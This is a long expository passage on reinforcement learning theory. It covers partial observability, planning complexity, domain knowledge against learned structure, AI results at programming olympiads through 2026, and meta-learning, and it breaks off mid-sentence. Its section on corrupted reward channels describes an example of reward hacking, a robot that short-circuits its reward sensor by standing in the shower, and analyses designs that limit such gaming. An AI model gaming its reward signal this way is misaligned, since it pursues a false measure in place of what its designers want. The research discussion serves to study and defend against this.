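A robot with a poor sensor may not know which room it is in. Theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The environment still has a state that determines what happens next, but the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. The lock without lights is an example, and it suggests why the number of attempts needed to learn can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

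The hard cases are those in which observations reveal nothing useful. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, exclude these cases by assuming that the environment is "weakly revealing". In its simplest form, this means that different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to noticeably different probabilities of what the agent will observe. If a house has only a kitchen and a hall, a thermometer that reads "warm" 60% of the time in the kitchen and 40% in the hall meets the condition, but one that reads the same in both rooms doesn't. Liu and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of episodes is enough in weakly revealing environments, though their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

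*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) lists other assumptions that make learning tractable. One is that the last $L$ observations and actions always determine the state. Learning then takes time polynomial in $X^L$ and $A^L$, where $X$ and $A$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. With ten observations and four actions, there are 64,000 windows of length three but about $10^{16}$ of length ten, so the assumption helps only if a short window is enough to determine the state.

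Engineers can also show the agent the hidden state during training if they use a simulator. For environments whose observations are informative in a sense close to weakly revealing, this reduces the number of samples known to be enough from quasi-polynomial (growing faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential) to polynomial. It is not known whether an agent could do as well without seeing the state.

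Partial observability also affects agents designed for several environments. Suppose a company sends its robot to one of $M$ houses each morning without telling it which. Even if the robot can see its position perfectly, it can't see which house it is in, so it faces a POMDP. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that learning in this setting is hard in the worst case, and a more favourable result for agents that are told at the end of each episode which house they were in. Labelling each day's records with the house can therefore make it much easier to train one robot for many houses.

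### Planning in a known environment

Even an agent that knows its environment completely has to work out what to do. If it has a list of all the states, it can do this easily by starting from the last step, finding the best action in each state, and working backwards. This takes roughly $S^2AH$ operations.

Planning becomes hard when a short description stands for a huge number of states. In propositional planning, the world consists of facts that are true or false, and each action requires some facts and changes others. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

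The shortest plan for a task can be extremely long. Suppose a panel has 40 switches, all off. The agent can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. The panel then works like a binary counter, and turning on all 40 switches takes $2^{40}-1$ moves, or about 1.1 trillion. If turning on a switch never turned off another, 40 moves would be enough. In general, if actions require only that certain facts be true, and never make a fact false, an agent can find a plan by taking every available action until nothing changes. With $n$ facts, at most $n$ of those actions make a new fact true, and the plan needs only those.

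Hidden states make planning harder too. Finding the best policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the states are listed explicitly, and it is still NP-hard if the agent can respond only to its latest observation. Liu and colleagues cite a quasi-polynomial planning algorithm for a subclass close to their own, so the same kind of assumption can help with both learning and planning.

### Rewards that may be false

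The bounds so far assume that the agent observes, at least on average, the reward its designers care about. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper gives every state a true reward and a "corruption function" that turns it into the reward the agent observes, and it defines regret using only the true reward.

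"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy has. Suppose a robot lives for 100 steps and can choose at each step whether to stand in the shower. In one world, each step in the shower is worth nothing and each step elsewhere is worth a point. In a second world, these values are swapped, but a corrupt sensor gives the same readings as in the first. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 30 steps in the shower, it loses 30 points in the first world and 70 in the second. Its two losses always add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50, which is half of what the worst policy loses.

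Standard agents can fail even when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt and that the agent can move around freely. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose nearly all the available reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two are, the loss can be 99%. Each state is the only source of information about its own reward, so the agent has no other evidence that could show a high reading is false.

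Two changes to the design make the limit useful. One lets the agent learn about a state while in another state, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. If the agent can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, it can learn all the true rewards. With two corrupt states, reports from five states are enough, because at most two can be wrong, so the majority must be right.

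The other is to make the agent less greedy. A "quantilising" agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. Its average loss per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/S}\right)^2,$$

provided high rewards are common enough. With two corrupt states out of 100, this is 26%, compared with as much as 99% for the agent that always chooses the highest reading. With one in a thousand corrupt, it is about 6%.

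### Which assumptions real tasks satisfy

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent can stay in any state it chooses. They say this is typically false outside toy problems, and that they assumed it because it is "theoretically convenient". Other assumptions are realistic only in some settings. Resets and visible states are easy to provide in a simulator, but a physical robot may break, and then the company has to buy a new one.

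Some conditions are hard to check anywhere. Steier points out that many guarantees for large problems rely on Bellman completeness, which requires the agent's set of candidate value estimates to remain closed under the calculation that works backwards from later rewards to earlier ones. Designers can rarely verify this in advance. Steier also warns against applying linear bounds to the features of an arbitrary neural network, and suggests checking whether prediction errors on fresh data grow with the length of the task. If they do, the features are probably wrong. (A wrong assumption can cost more than having no guarantee.)

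Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well bounds from earlier theories predict the performance of PPO, a popular algorithm that explores at random. To calculate the bounds, they listed every state, in some cases more than 100 million, of each of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, the Procgen games and small grid worlds. The bounds were poor predictors of where PPO succeeded.

A property that theorists had not singled out was a better predictor of PPO's success. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would bring the most reward on average if all its later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

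The ten-step lock also has this property but is still hard. Random behaviour opens the lock once in 262,144 attempts on average after the right first action and never after a wrong one, so the agent would need a vast number of trials to notice the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an "effective horizon", which combines the number of steps an agent has to search exhaustively with the number of random trials it needs to evaluate the point each search reaches. Their bounds are exponential in the effective horizon instead of the full length of the task, and in most of the 155 environments the effective horizon is much smaller. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to environments that involve chance.

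This is good evidence that some standard assumptions fail to capture what makes common benchmarks easy, though games with at most 200 steps are a limited sample of the tasks people care about. It also shows that designers partly control a task's difficulty. The effective horizon depends on the reward function and the agent's starting policy, so designers can shorten it by rewarding intermediate steps, like the lights on the lock, or by starting the agent with a policy learned from people or a similar environment.

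## Building in knowledge of a domain or letting the agent learn it

Designers who know something about an agent's environment can write it into the agent as a rule, choose a neural network whose structure reflects it, or leave it out and let the agent learn it from data. Robot vision has examples of all three, partly because cameras produce a lot of data and early computers could process very little of it.

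### A robot that steered by the carpet

In the early 1990s Ian Horswill, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a robot called Polly that gave tours of the seventh floor of the university's AI laboratory. It roamed the corridors until it met someone, then offered a tour. Visitors accepted by waving a foot, because its camera could see only their feet and legs. Horswill (1993) reports in *Polly* that the program was less than a thousand lines long and that an equivalent robot would cost about $10,000.

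To steer, Polly had to find out which side of the view had more free floor. The usual method needed two cameras. A computer matched edges and other features between the two images and worked out each feature's distance from how far it had shifted. The matching took a lot of computation. Polly had one camera and an image of only 64 by 48 pixels. In each column, the program moved up from the bottom until it reached a pixel with visible texture, and it counted everything below that pixel as free floor. If this strip was 30 pixels tall on the left and 12 on the right, there was more room on the left.

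This works because, on a flat floor, points that are farther away appear higher in the image. For a level camera at height $h$, a point on the floor at distance $d$ appears

$$y = \frac{fh}{d}$$

below the horizon, where $f$ depends on the lens. Doubling the distance halves the drop.

Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, derives Polly's method from the two-camera method and names the condition that each simplification needs. Steering only requires a comparison of the two sides, so any measure that grows with distance can replace the exact distance. Height in the image is such a measure if every obstacle rests on a flat floor. A texture detector can then replace an obstacle detector if the floor is plain and the obstacles aren't. Horswill calls the set of environments in which an agent works its habitat. If $H_g$ is the habitat of the general method and $C_1, \dots, C_n$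 are the sets of environments that meet the conditions, the habitat $H_s$ of the specialised method satisfies

$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n.$$

So Polly's method works wherever the two-camera method works and all the conditions hold. Engineers can also use the derivation to repair the method when a condition fails. In a building with patterned carpet, only the texture condition fails, so they can keep the height rule and look for another way to recognise the floor.

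Polly's assumptions saved a lot of computation. *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (Horswill, 1994) compares Polly with other robots of the time, including FINALE. Both robots' processors were rated at 16 million instructions per second, but FINALE took about half a minute to process an image, while Polly processed 15 images a second. Polly also drove at a metre per second, five times as fast as FINALE. The robots did different tasks, so the whole 500-fold difference in image processing can't be attributed to Polly's assumptions. By the spring of 1993, Polly had given more than a hundred tours.

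Polly had trouble wherever a condition failed. On the ninth floor, which was very shiny, it braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. Strong shadows could stop it too. It also mistook boundaries between carpets of different colours for obstacles, and Horswill had to add a routine to recognise them. These errors only made Polly stop when it didn't need to. But during tests at Brown University, the line between floor and wall was sometimes too faint for Polly to detect, so it could mistake a wall for more floor.

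An obstacle that doesn't touch the floor would be just as risky. If the camera is 50 cm above the floor, the lower edge of a shelf 25 cm up and a metre away lies on the same line of sight as a patch of floor two metres away. The robot would act as if it had twice as much room as it does.

Polly recognised the kitchen by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, but it failed completely from one direction whenever someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway. Polly couldn't learn, so it needed a new picture each time.

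The two-camera method also relies on an assumption. A plain floor has no features to match, so the system has to assume that the floor continues smoothly between the features it finds, and so it could miss a sudden drop between two plain surfaces. Horswill concludes that truly general systems are extremely rare, and warns that engineers may unconsciously choose test data that fit their hidden assumptions. He also suggests building both a fast specialised system and a slower general one into the same robot, and switching between them as conditions change.

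### Assumptions inside a network

Polly's texture detector made the same small calculation around every pixel, and Horswill chose that calculation himself. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, also repeats small calculations across the image, but it learns the numbers in them from data.

Suppose one layer of a network turns Polly's image, which has 3,072 pixels, into a new grid of the same size. If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer has $3{,}072^2$ weights to learn, or about 9.4 million. If each output depends only on the 3 by 3 block of pixels around it, the layer has 27,648 weights. If every position also uses the same nine weights, it has only those nine. Real layers run many such filters in parallel, so they have more. By restricting the layer in these two ways, the designer assumes that useful patterns are local and that a pattern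 means the same thing wherever it appears.

The second assumption conflicts with Polly's rule, under which a patch of texture low in the image counted as a near obstacle and the same patch higher up as a far one. A network made only of convolutions can't make this distinction, apart from some effects at the edges of the image, so designers usually add layers that can use position.

Using the same weights everywhere is one example of a symmetry constraint. A network $F$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if

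$$F(g \cdot x) = g \cdot F(x),$$

so that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. For convolution, $g$ is a shift of the image. Designers can also build in rotations. If a network predicts where two colliding blocks will go, turning the whole scene by 90 degrees should turn the prediction by 90 degrees. An equivariant network that has learned about a collision in one direction has learned about it in all of them. But where direction carries meaning, the constraint does harm. A network that has to give every rotated copy of an image the same label can't tell a 6 from a 9.

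Engineers can teach a network a symmetry instead of building it in, using data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the training examples. The network can still break the symmetry if the data don't follow it, but it has to train on more examples, eight times as many if each scene appears in eight orientations.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers keep overrating built-in knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the lesson as saying that approaches that scale with computing power tend to outperform those based on domain knowledge. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where programs that relied on search and learning overtook those that relied on human expertise as computing became cheaper.

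Polly fits this pattern in one respect. Its program spent most of its time waiting for the camera electronics and the motor controller, so a faster processor would not have helped much, and no amount of computing would have stopped it from braking for shadows. But Sutton described a trend over decades, and Horswill couldn't wait twenty years for cheaper computers. A designer with a fixed budget and a known building has to work with the computers available at the time.

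Image recognition later provided another test. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that patterns are local. A vision transformer instead cuts an image into patches and learns from data which ones to combine, with very little built in about which are neighbours. Google researchers introduced it in 2020 and found that it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and better after training on 300 million. Goldblum and colleagues saw the same reversal on a smaller scale with GoogLeNet and ViT. This supports Sutton, since the built-in assumption helped while data were scarce and the network could learn a substitute once there were enough. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that they matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.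 The assumption may help little with that much data, but it doesn't seem to do much harm either.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested symmetry more directly. It compared transformers with built-in symmetry, called equivariant networks, to ordinary ones on a benchmark of rigid-body interactions, varying network size, training length and the number of examples. The equivariant networks learned more from the same data, though ordinary networks could close this gap with long enough training on augmented data. With equal computing power, the equivariant networks did better at every budget tested.

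Performance followed a power law in the amount of computing, so the exponents determine whether the equivariant network would keep its advantage with much more computing. Suppose that with $C$ units of computing the error is $C^{-0.5}$ for the equivariant network and $2C^{-0.5}$ for the ordinary one. The ordinary network then always needs four times as much computing to reach the same error. If its error were $2C^{-0.55}$ instead, it would catch up at $C = 2^{20}$, or about a million units.

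Brehmer and colleagues' result is evidence against a strong reading of Sutton, in which built-in structure stops helping once computing power is plentiful. But the result comes from a single benchmark, where the symmetry actually holds. The laws that govern colliding blocks are the same in every direction and in every building, so knowledge of this kind is much safer to build in than a fact about one laboratory, such as its plain carpet.

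Such comparisons also depend on how researchers divide the compute budget between a larger network and longer training. Brehmer and colleagues found that the best division differs between the two kinds of network, so reusing a division tuned for one will make the other look worse than it is.

### Knowledge of a domain and focus on it

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but still want AI to specialise. They see no contradiction, because they distinguish domain knowledge, which is what designers know about a domain and write into the system, from what they call domain specialization, or domain focus, which means concentrating a system's training and capacity on one domain. Horswill's height rule is domain knowledge. A company that trained a standard network only on recordings of kitchens being cleaned would be using domain focus, even if its engineers knew nothing about kitchens. A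 convolutional network trained on every sort of picture has some knowledge about images built in but little domain focus.

Their example is protein folding. They argue that as computing grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins because unrelated tasks would take up some of its capacity. This distinction between building in knowledge and specializing is useful, since evidence against hand-written rules is often presented as evidence against specialists. But they attribute the success of their main example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, to both task-specific training and task-specific architecture, so we can't tell how much the specialization contributed.

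### Programming olympiads in 2024 and 2025

Competitive programming is a better test, because several groups have published scores with and without particular components. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. In recent years it has had six problems worth 100 points each, spread over two five-hour sessions. Each problem has subtasks that earn partial credit. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

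OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, the company's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system was based on o1, a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI specialized the model by training it further on hard programming problems, and its engineers designed rules by hand for selecting which solutions to submit.

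Following these rules, the system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, along with 256 test inputs. It ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned this formula on problems from earlier olympiads. The system submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. The rules contain mostly knowledge about how the contest awards points and very little about algorithms.

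o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of the same candidates at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-made selection rules added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection rules, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, which shows that it had generated enough good programs for a gold medal but its rules had not selected them.

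OpenAI also measured the effects of training and selection separately on CodeForces, a programming competition site that rates participants much as chess federations do. The general model o1 was rated 1673, and extra training on programming raised this to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the remaining selection rules raised it to 2214. Selection therefore added 407 points, compared with 134 from the extra training. The gain from training may not be due entirely to the focus on programming, because it also reflects extra computing that OpenAI could have used to train on a broad mix of tasks.

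OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same olympiad problems, which had appeared after its training data ended. Within the limit of 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 395.64. The engineers had it produce 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, without splitting the problems into subtasks or grouping the candidates. In training, o3 had also developed its own ways of checking programs. For some problems, it writes a slow but reliable program and compares the results with those of its fast one. This check does part of the job of the procedure that OpenAI's engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

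Both systems had the same problems and submission limit, but almost everything else differed. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning and on more recent data, while o1-ioi had far more candidates to choose from. The result shows that a stronger model can win by a wide margin without these hand-made rules. To find out whether the rules were still useful, OpenAI would have had to run o3 with them.

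For another general model, such rules still mattered a great deal. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to generate 5,000 candidates for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. Random selection scored 300.10. Grouping the candidates by behaviour and having the model judge pairs of them in a tournament raised the score to 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The model, the candidates and the submission limit stayed the same, so selection alone accounted for the gain of almost 147 points. Picking the candidates with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule OpenAI used for o3, scored only 277.36, so even a simple rule that works for one model may not work for another.

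OpenAI relied less on specialised methods in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the company trained no model for that year's contest and used a group of general reasoning models. The best of them, which OpenAI used without modification, had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used another model and a simple heuristic to choose what to submit. The system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

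In September 2025 OpenAI's general models also solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved eleven. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems and an experimental model solved the last. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said the system chose its submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

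OpenAI's rise from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025 fits the bitter lesson well, but the problems, the models and the training all changed between the two contests. "General-purpose" here means that OpenAI didn't train a model for the event. The models may still have been trained heavily on programming, in which case their results are evidence against hand-made rules but not against focusing on a domain.

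### The 2026 olympiad

The following year, a specialised system from the chipmaker NVIDIA outscored the best human contestant at IOI 2026. The system scored 535.4, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system had the same time limit as the students, the same 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. But it had up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, so the comparison doesn't hold computing power constant.

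NVIDIA's method has five rounds. In each of the first four, the model generates 200 candidate programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. It then gives the model the scores and some of the best programs to use in the next round. For the live contest, the engineers enlarged the last round to 1,000 candidates and ranked them by running them on test inputs that the model had generated. They also reduced the precision of the model's arithmetic. This lowered its score on a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but made it 3.7 times as fast, so it could produce more candidates in the time available.

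These adaptations may not have mattered much. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of their method five times on the 2026 problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is about 14 points above this average and well inside the range, so one live run can't show that tuning the system for the contest helped. The standard version's average also beats the best human score, though even that version is specialised for competitive programming.

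The same group's tests on the 2025 problems give a better view of domain focus, because they include models before and after the specialised training. These are scores for a single attempt, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | general | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | general | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | general | 55.3% |
| Nemotron Ultra, after specialised training | specialised | 50.7% |
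| Nemotron Nano, after specialised training | specialised | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra, before | general | 45.5% |
| Nemotron Nano, before | general | 21.7% |

Specialised training more than doubled the score of the small model, Nano, and lifted it above the general version of Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each word it processes. Ultra gained only about five points. A strong general model may have less to gain, but Ultra also had less specialised training. Nano went through 1.2 million worked examples three times and then had reinforcement learning, while Ultra went through about 478,000 examples once. The specialised version of each model had more training in total than the general version it was compared with. To isolate the effect of specialising, researchers would have to give another copy of the same starting model an equal amount of extra training on a broad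 mix of tasks.

Three general models still beat both specialists on a single attempt. All the models had the same problems, grading and number of attempts, but they come from different companies and differ in size and training. The comparison also leaves out the five-round method used in NVIDIA's system, which raised the specialised Ultra's score on the 2025 problems from 304 points out of 600 on a single attempt to 502. A fair comparison of specialist and generalist would run GLM 5.2 through the same rounds with the same processors.

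The specialists also got most of their knowledge of how to solve the problems from general models, although NVIDIA's engineers chose which problems to focus on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated the worked examples used in training, but for the live contest NVIDIA switched to examples from GLM 5.2 because that model scored higher with shorter answers. The switch raised Ultra's single-attempt score from 50.7% to 59.4%, still below GLM 5.2's own 66.0%. Reinforcement learning without any examples raised Nano's score only from 21.7% to 24.9% in 30 training steps.

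By late October 2026, general models had gone further. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on problems from three years of the olympiad, including 2026. Each model works inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, where it can write and test programs. It gets no scores while it works, and only its final program for each problem counts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so they fully solved every 2026 problem without the 50 scored submissions that NVIDIA's system could use. Both models had finished training before the 2026 problems came out. Gemini 4 Argon cost an average of $5.31 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra cost $6.50.

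The models in this comparison are again from different companies, and NVIDIA's model competed live while the others were run after the contest. But hand-made selection rules can't improve on a perfect score, so Sutton's prediction has come true on these problems. The result is weaker evidence about domain focus, because neither score shows how much of the models' training was on programming. A Gemini or GPT model trained on millions of programming problems may have had more training in that domain than NVIDIA's specialist, even though it can also do many other things.

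## How the range of training tasks shapes generalisation

A cleaning robot trained only in houses with one dusty room will learn to stop searching once it finds dust, even though nobody told it to. Designers therefore also choose a task class when they choose the training tasks.

### How an agent learns to learn

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts an agent trained in one maze, which learns the way through that maze, with an agent trained in many mazes, which learns how to explore a new one. The second kind of training is called meta-learning.

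One form of meta-reinforcement learning uses a neural network with memory. Each training episode starts with a task drawn at random from a distribution. The agent isn't told which task it has, and its memory starts empty. Over many episodes, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average reward. The engineers then freeze the weights, so the agent can learn about a new task only through its memory.

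This process leads to Bayes' rule without anyone programming it in. Suppose the kitchen is dusty on 90% of nights in half of the training houses and on 10% of nights in the other half. Of the houses where it was dusty on the first night, nine in ten are of the dustier kind, so the share that are dusty again on the second night is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%.$$

A network that fits its training data will therefore predict dust with a probability of 82% after one dusty night. Someone who started with even odds and applied Bayes' rule would give the same answer. In general, if $P(\theta)$ is the share of training episodes that use task $\theta$, the prediction with the lowest average log loss is

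$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything seen so far in the episode. The weights in this mixture come from how often the engineers used each task, and not from program length as in Solomonoff's method.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 small problems with known best strategies, ten involving prediction and four involving a choice between two actions with uncertain rewards. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best possible learner for each distribution of tasks. But networks match the best learner only if they can represent the best strategy and training finds it, and Mikulik and colleagues note that either condition may fail on harder problems.

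Even when both conditions hold, the agent is the best learner only for its training distribution. The theory assumes that the real task comes from that distribution. The counting argument that applies to sequences of tasks also shows that no record of past tasks can prove this assumption.

The weight given to each training task matters, as well as which tasks are included. Suppose one training house in a thousand has an open stairwell that loses the robot 100 points, and checking for stairwells loses it 0.2 points per house. Ignoring stairwells loses only 0.1 points per house on average, so the best strategy is never to check. If the company then sells the robot in a town where one house in ten has such a stairwell, the robot loses an average of ten points per house, even though it met stairwells in training. Ortega and colleagues warn that strategies trained for the best average can be brittle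 in this way, and suggest giving more weight to the tasks on which the agent does badly.

A task distribution can also arise without anyone designing it. Ortega and colleagues show that if an agent with limited memory learns from one long stream of data, it will keep returning to the same memory state. These returns divide the stream into segments, and the agent learns from the segments as if they were separate tasks. Its designers then have little control over what it learns to adapt to.

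### Two rooms with linked dust

Suppose a robot can clean either the kitchen or the hall each night and earns a point if the room it picks is dusty. In half of its training houses, the kitchen is dusty on 90% of nights and the hall on 10%. In the other half, these numbers are swapped. The two probabilities always add up to one, so finding the hall clean is as good a sign that the kitchen is usually dusty as finding dust in the kitchen.

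The best strategy for these houses is to keep a count. The robot adds one for each dusty kitchen or clean hall and subtracts one for each clean kitchen or dusty hall. It goes to the kitchen if the count is above zero, goes to the hall if the count is below zero, and tosses a coin to decide if the count is zero. With this strategy it loses only about 0.6 points on average, however long it works.

Now suppose the company sells the robot to a family whose kitchen is dusty on 90% of nights and whose hall is dusty on 60%. If the robot starts in the hall, it will probably find dust there and count this as evidence that the kitchen is clean. More dust in the hall reinforces the mistake. In about one case in six, the robot ends up staying in the hall permanently and loses 0.3 points a night, or about 110 a year. It doesn't go back to check the kitchen, because in its training houses checking the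 hall gave it just as much information as checking the kitchen.

If the kitchen is dusty on 40% of nights and the hall on 10%, the robot keeps switching between the rooms, because frequent failures in either one send it back to the other. It spends a fifth of its nights in the hall, however long it runs. A real network might not follow the counting rule so exactly, since it only learns to respond well to histories that are common in training.

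Theorists call problems like this bandits, after slot machines, and call each option an arm. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained networks on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes of 100 choices each. In some training runs the arms were linked, so that their payoff probabilities added up to one, and in others they were independent. The researchers tested each type of agent on both types of problem. Agents trained on linked arms did better than those trained on independent arms when the test arms were linked, but worse when they were independent.

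The agents could handle new probabilities as long as the link held. Those trained only on pairs of 10% and 90%, or of 25% and 75%, did well across the whole range of linked pairs. But those trained only on 40% and 60%, the hardest pair, did rather poorly on the others.

Narrow training can be very valuable when its assumptions hold. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, one of ten arms gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1 point, but the amount revealed which arm gave 5. With five choices per episode, the trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, averaging 20.55 points. Searching the ten arms without the clue averages only 11 points. Two standard algorithms designed for independent arms couldn't use the clue.

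In the extreme case, an agent can learn to ignore its rewards. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) point out that if the first arm of a bandit always gives a much larger reward in training, a network with memory will learn to pull it regardless of the rewards it receives. They also trained agents on a grid where collecting a heart earned a point and stepping on a trap lost one. When they swapped the two rewards, an ordinary network with memory kept collecting hearts and lost points.

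The researchers also built a network that applies the same small learning rule at every connection. It has no built-in way to treat one input differently from another, so it has to learn in each new game which object is worth collecting. This network coped with the swap. In the original game, however, it earned almost no reward at first and had to learn which object to collect, which the ordinary network had already learned.

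### How many levels an agent needs

An agent may also train on too few examples of the class of tasks it will be used on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) measured this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games from OpenAI. A program generates each game's levels, varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear.

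In one study, researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of several games and tested them on levels drawn from that game's full range. The generalisation gap is the average score on training levels minus the average score on new ones. Agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels trained for about two million steps on each, while an agent with 100,000 levels trained for about 2,000. The extra practice on each level didn't make up for having fewer levels. For learning about the whole game, two million steps in one level are closer to one example than to two million. If each level counts as one example, the statistical bound for a finite class of rules shrinks by a factor of ten between 100 levels and 10,000.

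In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain number of levels, adding more also raised the agent's score on the training levels themselves. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an ordinary Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

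The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds. In both cases the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. A small gap is therefore good evidence that an agent has learned its game, but not that it can play a different one.

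### Adapting within minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a far wider range of tasks. It trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a goal, a landscape, some objects, sometimes other players, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. The agent may not be told all the rules, so it has to experiment.

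An attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA had up to six attempts at each task in training. The world reset after each attempt but AdA's memory didn't, so it could try a combination of objects, see it fail and try another. The team then gave AdA new, hand-designed tasks. With its weights frozen, it adapted to them within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

Most XLand tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent much. The team filtered them, for instance by comparing AdA's score with the score of a policy that did nothing, and trained AdA mainly on tasks it could almost do. This curriculum strongly improved the agent but also changed the distribution of tasks it learned from. If the theory of meta-learning applies here, AdA approximates the best learner for the tasks that passed the filter, which may not be the best learner for XLand as a whole.

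The Adaptive Agents Team found that adaptation depended on the number and complexity of the training tasks and on the network's size and memory. A larger network helped less when the tasks were too simple. A basic recurrent network, an older design with a more limited memory, couldn't adapt to the tasks at all.

AdA's success on new tasks can't come from having seen most of them, because playing a million tasks a second for a billion years would cover only about $3 \times 10^{22}$ of the $10^{40}$ possible tasks. But $10^{40}$ is a poor measure of variety, since forty choices with ten options each produce that many combinations. All the tasks share the same physics, controls and way of describing goals, and the experiments do not show how AdA would perform on tasks without these features.

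Later work on generalist agents still optimises an average over tasks, but looks for them in more places. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the objective as

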